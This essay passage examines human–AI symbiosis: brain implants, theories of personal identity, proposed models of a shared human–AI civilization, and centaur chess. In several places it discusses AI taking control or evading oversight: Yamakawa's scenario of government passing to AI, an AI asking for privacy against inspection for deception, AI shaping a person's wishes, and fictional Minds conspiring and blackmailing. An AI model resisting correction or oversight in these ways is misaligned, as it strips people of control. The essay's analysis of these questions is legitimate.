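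Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* quotes a company post from 25 November that puts the number at "30+". In July 2024, Musk predicted that a thousand people would have the implant by 2026, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*. American regulators have now approved a more advanced trial, but not the sale of the device.

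Researchers measure communication in bits, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no choice when both answers are equally likely. Picking the right square out of 1,024 takes ten such choices, so someone who does this once a second communicates 10 bits a second. In October Neuralink announced a record of 11.32 bits a second for controlling a cursor, in a post that the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat (2026) reproduces. The company says able-bodied people average 8 to 10 with a mouse. Nobody has independently checked the comparison.

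This is a remarkable achievement for people who can't move their hands. The best participant in a Stanford study published in 2017 managed 3.7 bits a second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant*. The rate has roughly tripled in nine years, although the devices and tests differed. In 2024 Musk predicted that Neuralink would beat the record "by orders of magnitude". University researchers have also made great progress with speech. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a man with the paralysing disease ALS used their implant independently for two years and worked full time.

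Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, can move a cursor with his implant, which lets him use AI as anyone else would. *The Merge*, Vance's LIFE cover story about him, overstates this when it describes him as having AI "fused right into his brain". Neuralink has also let one participant give commands to Grok, an AI agent that carries them out on a computer. CHIP's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) calls this a prototype and notes that the company has published no detailed figures on its speed or accuracy. The implant only reads from the brain, so the user still has to see or hear Grok's answers. Neuralink is developing another implant, Blindsight, that would send images directly into the brain, but no human has received one.

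Altman and OpenAI have invested in a rival, Merge Labs, which raised $252 million in its first funding round. Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026) reports that Merge hasn't said publicly what its product will be for, and that the company grew out of a nonprofit that used ultrasound to detect brain activity, including signals related to hearing in people with brain injuries. This kind of ultrasound tracks blood flow, which lags brain cell activity by a second or more, so it seems unlikely to allow very fast communication.

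### The bandwidth argument

Musk's case for symbiosis relies on an argument about bandwidth, the rate at which information can pass between a person and a machine:

1. People think much faster than they can speak or type.
2. Their mouths and hands therefore limit what they can contribute when they work with AI.
3. An implant with enough capacity would remove that limit.
4. People with such implants could keep up with AI.

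Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, distinguishes how much brain activity an implant can record from how fast a person can express anything with it. Increasing the first needn't increase the second. Paradromics (2026), which makes another implant, reports rates of 204 and 232 bits a second, about twenty times Neuralink's record. But its subjects were sheep, which were listening to tones rather than trying to communicate, and the software identified which tone each sheep had heard.

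The first premise is doubtful too. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech surveyed how fast people process information in tasks as different as typing, playing video games and memorising cards, and found that the rate was usually about 10 bits a second. For example, a fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist communicates about 10 bits a second.

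Zheng and Meister also consider the game Twenty Questions, in which one player silently thinks of something and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. The thinker makes her choice without using her mouth or hands, so slow fingers can't limit her speed as they might in typing. Twenty answers can distinguish about a million things (2^20). If she takes a few seconds to choose one, she has selected about 20 bits in that time, which is 10 bits a second or less.

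If people think at only 10 bits a second, a better connection to a computer won't help them keep up with an AI. Suppose the AI makes a million evenly balanced yes-or-no choices every second. A person could make ten of them, or one in 100,000, even with a perfect implant. If she actually thought at 1,000 bits a second, a perfect implant would let her make one in 1,000. Licklider already worried that computers were too fast to wait for one person, and he proposed letting them serve other people in the meantime.

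Jiang points out that these estimates come from behaviour, so people may have a faster inner stream of thought that nobody has measured. The estimates also count only the choices that matter to a task. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes a few decisions a second about which face to turn, and the estimates leave out the far more complicated work of her fingers, muscles and sense of touch. An implant could capture some of this activity, but more signals from her muscles wouldn't help her think about the cube.

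A faster implant would also pick up words that the user had considered and decided not to say. She would have to confirm which ones she meant, and Jiang expects confirmation to limit communication more and more as implants improve. An AI that skipped this step and acted on whatever it read would know more about her, but it would be relying on a prediction rather than her consent.

Writing to the brain wouldn't easily solve the problem either. An implant couldn't simply copy a pianist's skill into another person, because the skill depends on the size of her hands, her muscle control and years of correcting mistakes. Copying factual knowledge might be easier, and Jiang leaves that question open.

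Slowness matters less if people only want to choose the goals. Ten bits are enough to pick one plan out of about a thousand, and a ship's captain can change course with a few words. So people may be able to have a say over what AI does without thinking as fast as it does, but then they would also have little need for an implant.

### The extended mind

People might also join with AI without surgery. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that things outside the head can be part of a person's mind. They compare Inga, who remembers that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street, with Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Because the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, they conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it.

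Clark and Chalmers don't think that everything people use becomes part of their minds. Otto's notebook counts because he always has it, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically. He also wrote down the address because he had accepted it as true, though Clark and Chalmers are less sure that this condition is necessary. Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that something can be closely connected to a mind without being part of it.

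Even if Clark and Chalmers are right about the notebook, AI fits their conditions less well. Otto writes the entries in his notebook himself, but an AI can give him conclusions he has never considered. If he trusts them automatically, without checking them, the AI may count as part of his mind, so by this test an AI becomes more fully part of someone as they supervise it less.

In *Position*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) try to avoid this outcome. They argue that AI already influences what people notice and which options they consider, often before conscious thought, so developers should treat it as part of the self. Safety would then depend on "co-regulation", in which the human and the AI constrain each other. Humans would set goals and make value judgments, while AI would find patterns and explore possibilities. The AI would have to justify its claims, show how uncertain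 it was and draw on varied sources.

These requirements would also be sensible for an AI that was merely a tool, so they don't depend on the AI being part of the self. Gutoreva and colleagues admit that researchers haven't directly validated their framework. They suggest measuring how well a person's decisions can be predicted from the AI's, and vice versa. This measure would be high if the two had adjusted to each other, but also if the person copied everything the AI suggested. They also suggest recording how often people depart from the AI's advice, which would help to tell these cases apart.

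They also want to reserve hard-to-automate work for humans. A superintelligence could do nearly all of that work, so this division of labor would last only if people had some other reason to keep it.

### An enhanced human or an AI with a human attached

Suppose a woman named Clara merges with a superintelligence that does 99.999 per cent of the combined mind's thinking. Is the result a much cleverer Clara, or an AI with Clara as a tiny part of it?

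The AI's share of the thinking doesn't settle whether Clara is in charge. About 80 per cent of the neurons in a human brain are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement, but nobody thinks this makes a person mainly their cerebellum. Clara might still be in charge if the AI served her aims as her cerebellum does when she reaches for a cup.

A disagreement between the two would reveal more. If Clara wanted to stop a project and the whole system stopped, she would be an enhanced human. If it carried on and she could only watch, she would be a passenger. Another test is to take away each part in turn. If the system would pursue the same goals just as well without Clara, she adds only her own experience of being there.

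Both tests could give misleading results if the connection were close enough. The AI might supply an idea before Clara was aware of thinking about the subject, and the idea would feel like her own. She might never disagree with the AI, either because it served her so well or because it had shaped the wishes she judged it by.

### Whether the person would survive

In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider questions whether people who merged with AI would still exist. Enthusiasts for merging often assume that a person is a pattern of memories and ways of thinking, which could continue on different hardware as a program does. Schneider objects that enhancement changes the pattern, and the theory doesn't specify how much change a person can survive. If the limit is too strict, someone who gave up a habit would cease to exist, but if it is too loose, almost any later being could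 count as the same person. A computer could also run two copies of a person's pattern, and they couldn't both be that person.

Schneider is also unsure whether a machine could be conscious. If it couldn't, and the merger replaced the parts of Clara's brain that make her conscious, nobody would be left to enjoy the new abilities, even if the system still talked exactly like her.

A common reply is that people could make the change gradually. Suppose surgeons replaced Clara's neurons one at a time with chips that did exactly the same job. A single replacement seems unlikely to end her life, and she would behave the same throughout. Chalmers used a similar case in 1995 to argue that consciousness would probably survive the process. Otherwise, he argued, it would either vanish suddenly when one particular neuron was replaced, which seems arbitrary, or fade while the person sincerely insisted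 that nothing had changed.

This reply is persuasive about chips that copy neurons exactly, but those chips wouldn't make Clara any cleverer. To improve her thinking, at least some of them would have to do something new. Small changes can also add up to a large one. If a process replaced 5 per cent of her remaining original memories and habits each year, she would barely notice the change in any one year, but after fifty years she would have only 8 per cent of them left.

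Growing up is a better precedent, because it does involve becoming cleverer. A woman of forty thinks very differently than she did at four and remembers little of that age, yet most people would say she survived. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) argues that survival matters less than how strongly a later person is connected to an earlier one through memory, character and intentions. On his view, Clara should ask how much of what she cares about in herself would continue in the merged being, as well as whether that being would be her.

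### Why a complete merger would end the partnership

Partnership requires two parties. If Clara and the AI became one mind with one set of aims, neither could refuse the other or hold the other accountable, just as two firms can't have a contract with each other after they merge. A joint evolutionary individual wouldn't necessarily end partnership, since it could contain many separate minds.

Merging might still be good for Clara. If she survived it and became wiser and happier, she might not miss having a partner. But it would not be a partnership, because she would have become a superintelligence herself.

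A partial merger could preserve the partnership if Clara could still disagree with the AI and disconnect it without losing the ability to run her own life. But whenever she did so, she would have only her ordinary human abilities to judge it with, so the capability gap would return just when she needed to contest a decision. She would also depend on the company that maintained the implant, which could have more power over her than an employer does.

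Even a complete merger would change little for people who hadn't merged. Some would refuse brain surgery, and others wouldn't be able to afford it. To them, the new Clara would be another superintelligence, though one that remembered being human. They would still need something to contribute, a say over shared goals and some way to hold her to account. Her memories might make her sympathetic, but people have often dominated others despite knowing what it is like to be human.

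## Proposed models of a shared civilization

People who never merged with a machine would have to live alongside AI as a separate party. Several writers have described how that could work, though only some call it symbiosis. Their models differ most clearly in whose decision would stand if humans and AI still disagreed when someone had to act.

### Humans keep the last word

Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI, wants to build a "humanist superintelligence". In *Toward Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) starts from the claim that humans matter more than technology, and wants a superintelligence that is contained, shares human values and always serves human well-being. In a longer statement for Microsoft that November, his examples were an AI companion for everyone, expert medical diagnosis and plentiful clean energy. Humans would choose these goals, and AI would have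 no say over them. Suleyman also doesn't want AI to have standing, and wrote in the title of an essay that August that developers must build AI "for people; not to be a person".

Suleyman would not mind the objection that this arrangement treats AI as a tool, because a tool is what he recommends. But a superintelligence might not remain one. In his Microsoft statement, he concedes that people would have to keep containing and aligning a self-improving system forever. He hopes to make this easier by limiting AI's autonomy and favouring systems built for particular fields. But a system that could only diagnose diseases would not far exceed humans at nearly all cognitive work. If his limits succeed, it may be because they prevent the capability gap, in which case they offer little guidance on how to live with it.

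Anthropic also gives humans the final say for now. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Claude may object to instructions and refuse to help with something it considers seriously wrong, even if Anthropic asks, but it must not lie to Anthropic, sabotage its work or resist when the company shuts it down or retrains it. Anthropic reasons that training is imperfect and nobody can yet verify whether an AI's values are good, so even an AI that is confident in its own judgment should accept correction.

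Anthropic hopes that Claude, which learned from the written record of human civilization, won't feel like an outsider to that civilization or see humans and AIs as opposing camps. The company promises to explain its reasoning, ask for Claude's views on major decisions that affect it, and give it more autonomy as trust grows. Anthropic leaves the long-term relationship between humans and AI for others to settle.

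Anthropic partly accepts the charge that Claude is a tool. It compares Claude to an employee but acknowledges that Claude doesn't consent as a human does, can't quit and gets no pay. It defends the arrangement mainly by saying it is meant for a period when people can't yet check an AI's values. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't give Claude much standing in the meantime. Claude's refusal lasts only until Anthropic retrains it, and Anthropic decides when it trusts Claude enough to change the terms. Most humans have little say in those terms either. The arrangement treats Claude as a tool with a right to object, and Anthropic doesn't present it as a plan for living with superintelligence.

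In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025), Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Zhao and colleagues propose that humans and AI work out shared values together, with humans changing as well as AI. They argue that imposing human values on a superintelligence isn't enough to make it safe, because it would have no good reason to keep those values. They expect a superintelligence to ask for privacy, dignity and a right to exist. Under their draft principles, humans would respect AI's privacy and adapt their laws, while AI would be altruistic, keep people safe and accept constraints.

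Zeng and colleagues propose a method with two parts. In the first, automated tests would find where an AI's values differ from people's, explain the differences and correct them, with humans making the final decisions. In the second, developers would give AI a sense of self and then empathy, so that it could recognise harm to others from its own experience. The researchers compare this to teaching a child, and think it has to start while humans can still control AI. They want both parts because an AI that understood people well could use that understanding to deceive them.

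Humans would contribute by teaching AI morality and setting an example. Zeng and colleagues think that a superintelligence's treatment of humanity will depend on the data people give it and on how people treat AI and the rest of nature. If they are right, this contribution is very important, but humans would make much of it early on.

Zeng and colleagues could answer that their AI is neither a tool nor a guardian, because it helps choose the values but humans make the ultimate decisions. These two roles conflict. For example, a superintelligence might ask people to stop reading its private thoughts when they want to keep checking them for deception. Zeng and colleagues favour both privacy for AI and close inspection of its values. Letting humans decide would mean the AI has privacy only when they permit it, while putting its privacy first would remove the oversight that makes their ultimate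 decision worth having. The AI might instead persuade people that inspection was wrong, and nobody could easily tell whether human values had evolved or people had given in to the AI. Zeng and colleagues call their principles a very initial design and say that nothing guarantees harmony.

### AI has the last word

Geoffrey Hinton doubts that people could keep a much more intelligent AI submissive, so he would rather make it care about them. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed giving AI maternal instincts. To the objection that this would make AI humanity's guardian, he answers that the baby is in control. He said a mother and her baby are the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. The mother gets up when her baby cries at night because evolution has made the crying very hard to ignore. He also expected that most AI mothers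 wouldn't want to remove the instinct, since they wouldn't want people to die.

The baby in Hinton's model has influence only where its mother already cares. It can get her out of bed but can't stop her from moving to another country, and if it screams because it wants to play with a knife, a good mother lets it scream. Humans in this position would supply company at most, and AI would interpret their distress and decide how to respond. Even on Kittay's view, in which care succeeds only if the other person takes it up, the baby takes part in the care but can't hold its mother to account. Hinton's answer therefore fails, though his model might still be a good one if the alternative were an AI that didn't care. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference, called the model the wrong framing and asked for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

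Hinton also admitted that he didn't know how to build such an instinct. Natural selection produced it over millions of years, as mothers who neglected their babies left fewer descendants. Rafizadeh suggests that very high intelligence might favour kindness anyway, since the most intelligent people tend to be among the kindest. Even if this is true of people, it may not be true of AI, which didn't evolve to live in groups as people did.

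The Japanese AI researcher Hiroshi Yamakawa plans for a superintelligence that humans can't control and that may put its own survival first. *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches* (Yamakawa, 2024) calls for a new field, post-singularity symbiosis, to study how people could survive and keep as many of their present values as possible. Researchers would try to understand what a superintelligence wanted, influence it, and help people adapt to it. *Toward the Post-Singularity Symbiosis Research* (Yamakawa, Hayashi and Okamoto, 2024) includes the well-being of AI among the field's aims.

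Yamakawa asks what humans would be worth to AI and suggests estimating when AI would stop needing them. His examples of human value include labour, physical resources, human culture as a source for AI's own ethics, and the records of human games that helped train the Go program AlphaGo. The Go example is discouraging because those records soon became unnecessary. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and by October 2017 its successor, AlphaGo Zero, had learned without any human games and beaten that version 100 games to 0.

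According to *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, Yamakawa was later asked the same question and said that AIs could learn from the robustness and redundancy that biological societies had developed over a long time. That seems plausible, but an AI that had finished learning from human societies wouldn't need to keep them.

He also considers giving humans some leverage. They could prepare electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics, or pretend to have more ways of shutting AI down than they do. He warns that this could destroy trust between the two sides. The pretence might also fail, since a superintelligence could read his proposal.

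In *Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue*, Yamakawa responds to the objection that one side would serve the other by saying that people should accept AI as a symbiotic partner instead of thinking in terms of master and servant. His own plans make this partnership hard to believe in. He expects government to pass from humans to humans and AI together, and then to AI. Of his ten draft principles for human survival, one calls AI a partner and four refer to life under its control. In *Life revolution scenario*, Yamakawa and Matsuo even propose handing control of technology to a society of digital life, because they think it could manage dangers that humans can't.

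In the comments on Yamakawa's *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto*, one reader objects that equal coexistence would require solving the alignment problem first. Another replies that the coexistence needn't be equal, and that Yamakawa accepts that humans might have little to offer an all-powerful AI. The reply is a fair defence of Yamakawa's realism, but it concedes most of the objection. Humans and AI could be partners in the middle stage, when they govern together, but the final stage would be guardianship at best.

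### A society of agents and people

All these models put humanity on one side and AI on the other. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) think this picture is almost certainly wrong. They expect intelligence to grow like a city, with eight billion people and eventually trillions of AI agents working in changing groups. Many of these groups would be centaurs, a chess term for a human and an AI working as one team. One person might direct many agents, one AI might serve many people, or many of both might work together. Bratton and colleagues, including James Manyika of Google, likewise expect artificial general intelligence to come from societies of agents rather than from one model.

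Some of the evidence comes from a study of reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, in which Evans and Agüera y Arcas took part. It found that these models work through hard problems by simulating a debate in which different points of view question and correct one another, even though developers had rewarded such models only for accurate answers. The researchers prompted and strengthened this behaviour, and concluded that it helped to explain the models' success. This supports the view that good reasoning is social, but it doesn't show that the society needs humans, whose participation may be less useful if a model can supply every side of a debate.

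A historical example from Evans and colleagues raises a similar doubt. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand what the whole system did for the economy, and the system was in a sense more intelligent than he was. People could contribute to a society of agents in the same way, but they would hardly have much say over its goals if they didn't know what it was for.

Evans and colleagues rely on institutions more than on correcting each AI separately to keep such a society in order. They compare this to a court, which works because everyone knows what a judge, a lawyer and a jury do, whoever fills those roles. AI systems with different values would also check one another. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm, and a court's AI might review another government branch's risk assessments.

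They answer the charge by saying that humans would stay "in the loop" and that no single intelligence, human or artificial, would regulate itself. Of all these models, this one deals best with standing, because nobody has to depend on a single AI's goodwill. People could challenge one AI by consulting another, as patients get a second opinion from another surgeon. This protects them only if some of the checking systems answer to humans and the AIs don't agree among themselves at human expense.

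The emphasis on roles makes that harder to guarantee. If it doesn't matter who fills a role, no role is reserved for humans, and a superintelligence would probably do most of them better. *Agent networks* (Neely, 2026) discusses a similar claim by Bratton and colleagues, that performance doesn't depend directly on whether a human or an AI fills a role. Neely, who advises companies on governance, agrees about performance but insists that a named person must be responsible for the whole system. Juries are another exception, because many defendants would care a lot whether their jury was human.

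Voting wouldn't solve the problem either. With eight billion people and one trillion agents, humans would make up 0.8 per cent of the members, and that share could shrink because agents can already copy themselves. Humans would need a veto, or offices that only they could hold. Evans and colleagues propose neither, so their answer works only if someone adds such protections and AI respects them.

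### The Culture

Iain M. Banks's Culture books, published between 1987 and 2012, describe the most detailed fictional version of a shared civilization. *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence* quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that the future will be "like Iain Banks's Culture series", a remark taken from Sebastian Mallaby's book about him. Hassabis was talking about asteroid mining and nearly limitless energy, but Banks was at least as interested in how people would live with machines far cleverer than they were.

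The Culture, the fictional civilization in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels, has no money and hardly any laws. Superintelligences called Minds run its spaceships and the vast artificial worlds where many of its people live. Banks explains in his 1994 essay "A Few Notes on the Culture" that humans and conscious machines have equal status. Nobody has to work, and machines too simple to be conscious do the dull jobs, so the Culture exploits no one.

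The case that the Culture's humans are citizens rather than pets starts with voting. According to the essay, anyone can call a ballot on any issue, and everyone with a reasonable claim to be affected, human or machine, gets one vote. In *Look to Windward* (2000), people on one artificial world vote repeatedly about a man's cable-car pylons. People can also leave, as a faction does when it rejects the Culture's war with the Idirans, a religious empire. Minds could read human thoughts, but doing so without permission is taboo, and in *Excession* (1996) other ships shun one that does it. A few people even help the Minds. Fal 'Ngeestra, in *Consider Phlebas* (1987), is one of a tiny group among trillions whose hunches can rival a Mind's forecasts.

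The argument that humans are the Minds' pets uses some of the same details. If so few people can help the Minds, nearly everyone else has no useful work to do. Banks accepts in the essay that people would find a life of mere enjoyment slightly empty, and says that the Culture's good works in other civilizations let them feel useful at second hand. The public also doesn't vote on some of the most important decisions. In *Excession*, a group of Minds conspires to provoke a war with a cruel species called the Affront, and the main resistance comes from other Minds. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a drone blackmails a champion player named Gurgeh into a mission against a foreign empire. The reader learns only at the end that the drone was working for the Culture's secret service. Horza, a character in *Consider Phlebas*, fights for the Idirans because he thinks machines rule the Culture.

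Banks's partial answer in the essay is that nobody in the Culture is in a position to dominate. He argues that ships and space habitats could be self-sufficient and would be hard to control from outside, so ties between them would be loose, while the people inside each one would depend on one another. He summed this up as "socialism within, anarchy without". This protects habitats from each other much better than it protects people from the Mind that runs their habitat and supplies their air. They rely on its good character and its wish to be well thought of by other Minds. In *Look to Windward*, AIs built without any trace of their makers' character promptly leave the physical universe, so the Minds that stay have some of their makers' character built in.

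Calling the Culture's humans pets goes too far, because they can vote and found breakaway civilizations. But the Minds can keep a war from the voters, and a person with a complaint against one Mind needs other Minds to take the complaint seriously. Banks's answer holds for daily life but fails for some of the largest decisions. The Culture is mostly a guardian arrangement, though its people have more freedom than most humans have ever had. Banks could decide that the Minds would stay kind for thousands of years, so the novels aren't evidence of how likely that is.

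### The models and the three conditions

The table applies the conditions to each model as its authors describe it, assuming that it works as they hope.

| Model | What humans contribute | Who has a say over the ends | Who has standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanist superintelligence | Goals and limits | Humans | Humans |
| Anthropic's constitution, for the present period | Goals and correction | Mainly Anthropic and its users, though Claude can object | Humans; Claude can refuse tasks but not retraining |
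| Super co-alignment | Moral teaching and part of the shared values | Both, with the ultimate decision left to humans | Both on paper, with no rule for conflicts between their rights |
| Maternal AI | Company at most | AI, influenced by human distress | AI |
| Post-singularity symbiosis | Culture, resources and lessons in resilience | Humans, then both, then AI | Both in the middle stage, but humans have no secure standing in the last |
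| Society of agents and people | Work in mixed teams and some oversight | Whoever fills the important roles | Both, if some of the checking systems answer to humans |
| The Culture | Company and, very rarely, useful judgment | Both, except when Minds act in secret | Minds; humans can vote and leave, but need Minds to enforce a complaint |

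## Whether symbiosis is a passing stage

Most proposals for a shared civilization describe a lasting arrangement, but the first writers on human–machine symbiosis expected it to end. In 1960 Licklider predicted a "fairly long interim" in which people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together, before machines came to dominate thinking alone. A study group on Air Force research had estimated that machines alone wouldn't do much thinking of military significance before 1980. From this, Licklider allowed about five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it. He added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500," but he thought those years should be the most creative and exciting in intellectual history.

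The British mathematician I. J. Good also expected symbiosis to be a passing stage. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he wrote that until someone built an ultraintelligent machine, one far better than any human at all intellectual work, the best feats would perhaps come from people and machines working very closely together. His example was chess, where the machine calculates faster and more accurately and the player has more imagination. He expected the player's advantage to be temporary, because many ideas that take imagination from an amateur are routine for a master. He also thought symbiosis would shorten this stage, since impressive joint feats by about 1980 would attract large grants for building better machines. He thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before 2000.

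Both dates were too early, but Licklider and Good could still be right about the order of events. Chess is the best place to check, because it has the longest public record of people and computers working together at the highest level.

### Chess with computer partners

In 1985 Garry Kasparov played 32 chess computers at once and beat them all. In 1997, as world champion, he lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) describes the idea of humans and machines playing as partners to reach a higher level than either could alone. He called this advanced chess and tried it in León, Spain, in June 1998, against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov. Each player could consult a computer during the game.

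Kasparov and Topalov drew the match 3–3. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess, so the computers may have removed much of his advantage by catching tactical mistakes he would otherwise have punished. Six games are too few to be sure.

The most famous result came in 2005, when Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire, won an online "freestyle" tournament that allowed any combination of people and computers. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), some of their grandmaster opponents were rated 1,000 points higher. Without computers, a player rated 1,000 points below an opponent should score about one point in 300 games. In the final, the amateurs beat the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and his partner by 2.5 to 1.5. They used three ordinary computers and finished ahead of Hydra, a machine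 built for chess.

The winners explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually chose up to three promising moves, based on experience or the programs' suggestions. Each player then investigated different continuations, and they compared the evaluations of two programs, Shredder and Fritz. They knew how each program evaluated particular kinds of position. They also tried to make up for the "horizon effect", a program's inability to account for anything that happens just after the last move it has calculated.

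In the third game of the final, they chose an opening that Stephen had tried in hundreds of online games, including a strong move he had found in a correspondence game. A little later, nearly every program recommended a quiet pawn move, but they moved their queen instead because they thought Dobrov would have to put his own queen on a worse square. They went on to win.

Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess* quotes Kasparov's conclusion that weak players with a better process had beaten both a strong computer alone and strong players with a worse process. The winning amateurs gained much of their advantage from the programs' blind spots, and better programs would have fewer to exploit. This weakens the result as evidence that human–machine teams have a future, which is how people often cite it.

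To find out which human skills mattered in this kind of chess, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (2023), compared the same players' results in conventional tournaments, centaur tournaments and engine tournaments, where people set up a program that then plays by itself. Ordinary chess skill no longer gave players an advantage once they had engines. Some people were consistently better than others at working with an engine, but this ability was unrelated, or even negatively related, to ordinary skill. Strong players may have overruled the engine too often, but the comparison can't establish whether this was the reason.

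The freestyle chess series that began in 2005 had held eight tournaments by 2008, according to *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. Teams of humans and computers, known as centaurs, were still doing well in 2014, when 30 entrants played a 29-round event and could decide before each round whether to take part in the game or leave it to an engine. The winner, Intagrand, was a team of four people with computers that scored 20.5 points out of 29, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014). Kevin Kelly reported in *Wired* that centaurs won 53 games in the event and engines won 42. Those totals don't show which was stronger, because centaurs may have played more games.

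In 2017 an engine won a similar tournament, and the best centaur came third. That year Kasparov still thought a machine with the right human operator could beat the best machine alone. One tournament isn't enough to prove him wrong, but chess engines have improved greatly since then.

Correspondence chess should give a human the best chance to contribute, because players have days to think about each move and the main competitions let them use engines. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, by a player who has competed since before engines were much help, reports that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses. By contrast, a summary on Slashdot reports that 119 of the 136 games in the 32nd championship, which ended in 2022, were draws. Human error decided some of the other 17.

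The draws suggest that the humans had very little left to add, but don't prove that they added nothing. Two nearly perfect players would probably draw at chess anyway, so a small human contribution might not affect the result. The period in which a human clearly improved a strong chess machine seems to have lasted from the late 1990s until some time in the 2010s. That is close to the fifteen years Licklider allowed for symbiosis, although it began decades later than he expected.

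### What players have learned from AI

Chess players kept using computers even after humans could no longer improve the computers' play. Kasparov describes how a child with a laptop can now play an opponent of grandmaster strength at home, so countries with few coaches can produce top players. Bobby Fischer became a grandmaster at 15 in 1958, and nobody broke his record until 1991. By 2010 it had been broken twenty more times. Kasparov also noticed that people were starting to play more like computers, judging a move by whether it worked rather than whether it looked right.

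Go players seem to have learned something similar. In a study published in 2023, Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a strong Go program to judge the quality of more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had made since 1950. Play improved markedly after AI surpassed the best humans in 2016. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried before, and these were more often good. They may partly have been memorising openings the AI often played, but the researchers found novel moves even after allowing for such copying.

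AI can also teach experts ideas that they wouldn't easily find for themselves. Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere extracted unfamiliar ideas from the chess program AlphaZero and turned them into puzzles for four leading grandmasters. All four solved more puzzles of the same kind after studying AlphaZero's answers. The result is promising, though the sample is small.

People can sometimes beat a superhuman program. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program without a computer's help during play. He tricked it into ignoring a threat to a large circular group of its stones, a threat most human players would have noticed. Pelrine had learned this tactic from another program, which found it by playing the Go program repeatedly. So people could still help expose an AI's mistakes after it had surpassed them, though in this case a machine had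 to find the weakness first.

### Research and programming in 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared programming with chess in a February 2026 interview with Ross Douthat of *The New York Times*. He said that software was already in its "centaur phase", in which a person working with AI does better than either alone. He thought the phase might even increase demand for programmers for a while, but that it could be very short.

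The AI companies' own figures are consistent with such a phase. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can work under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI said people still set the research priorities. *Help Net Security* reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed a human to intervene.

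Anthropic reported in September that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work. At the same monthly increase, the share would reach 100 per cent in early 2028, but there is little reason to expect a constant rate. Growth may slow if the easiest work came first, or it may accelerate as Claude improves.

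Both companies measured themselves, and both benefit if investors think their research is speeding up. Anthropic also used its own models to decide how much of the work Claude had led. These figures are therefore better evidence of the direction of change than of its size.

Independent evidence is less favourable to AI. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the people who had written the papers rejected both results. The outcome was similar when the researchers repeated one of the tests with an OpenAI model. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, and the original authors may have preferred their own approach. Still, the agents could carry out a project without reliably producing research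 that experts would accept.

People therefore still had a good deal to add to AI research in 2026. But the meta-analyses of human–AI teams found that in many narrower tasks, these teams already did worse than AI alone.

### Whether chess is a misleading precedent

Much of the difficulty in research is deciding what is worth finding out. A machine can become unbeatable at chess without facing that question, because the rules define what counts as winning. The record of 2026 supports this objection so far, since people set OpenAI's research priorities and the experts in the study by Kirgis and colleagues rejected work that the agents had completed. But choosing a good question is also a skill, and AI could learn it. If people kept the right to choose research goals after AI had become better at choosing them, they would be more like the client of a research team than a member of it.

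Chess also has closed rules. A program can play millions of games against itself and get a clear result from each one, but nobody can run a drug trial or a new school system millions of times. This difference seems to have mattered, because AI has improved fastest where a program can check its answers. But AI research has no closed rules either, and the share of it that Claude leads has apparently grown quickly. Open-ended work may therefore only delay the end of the centaur phase.

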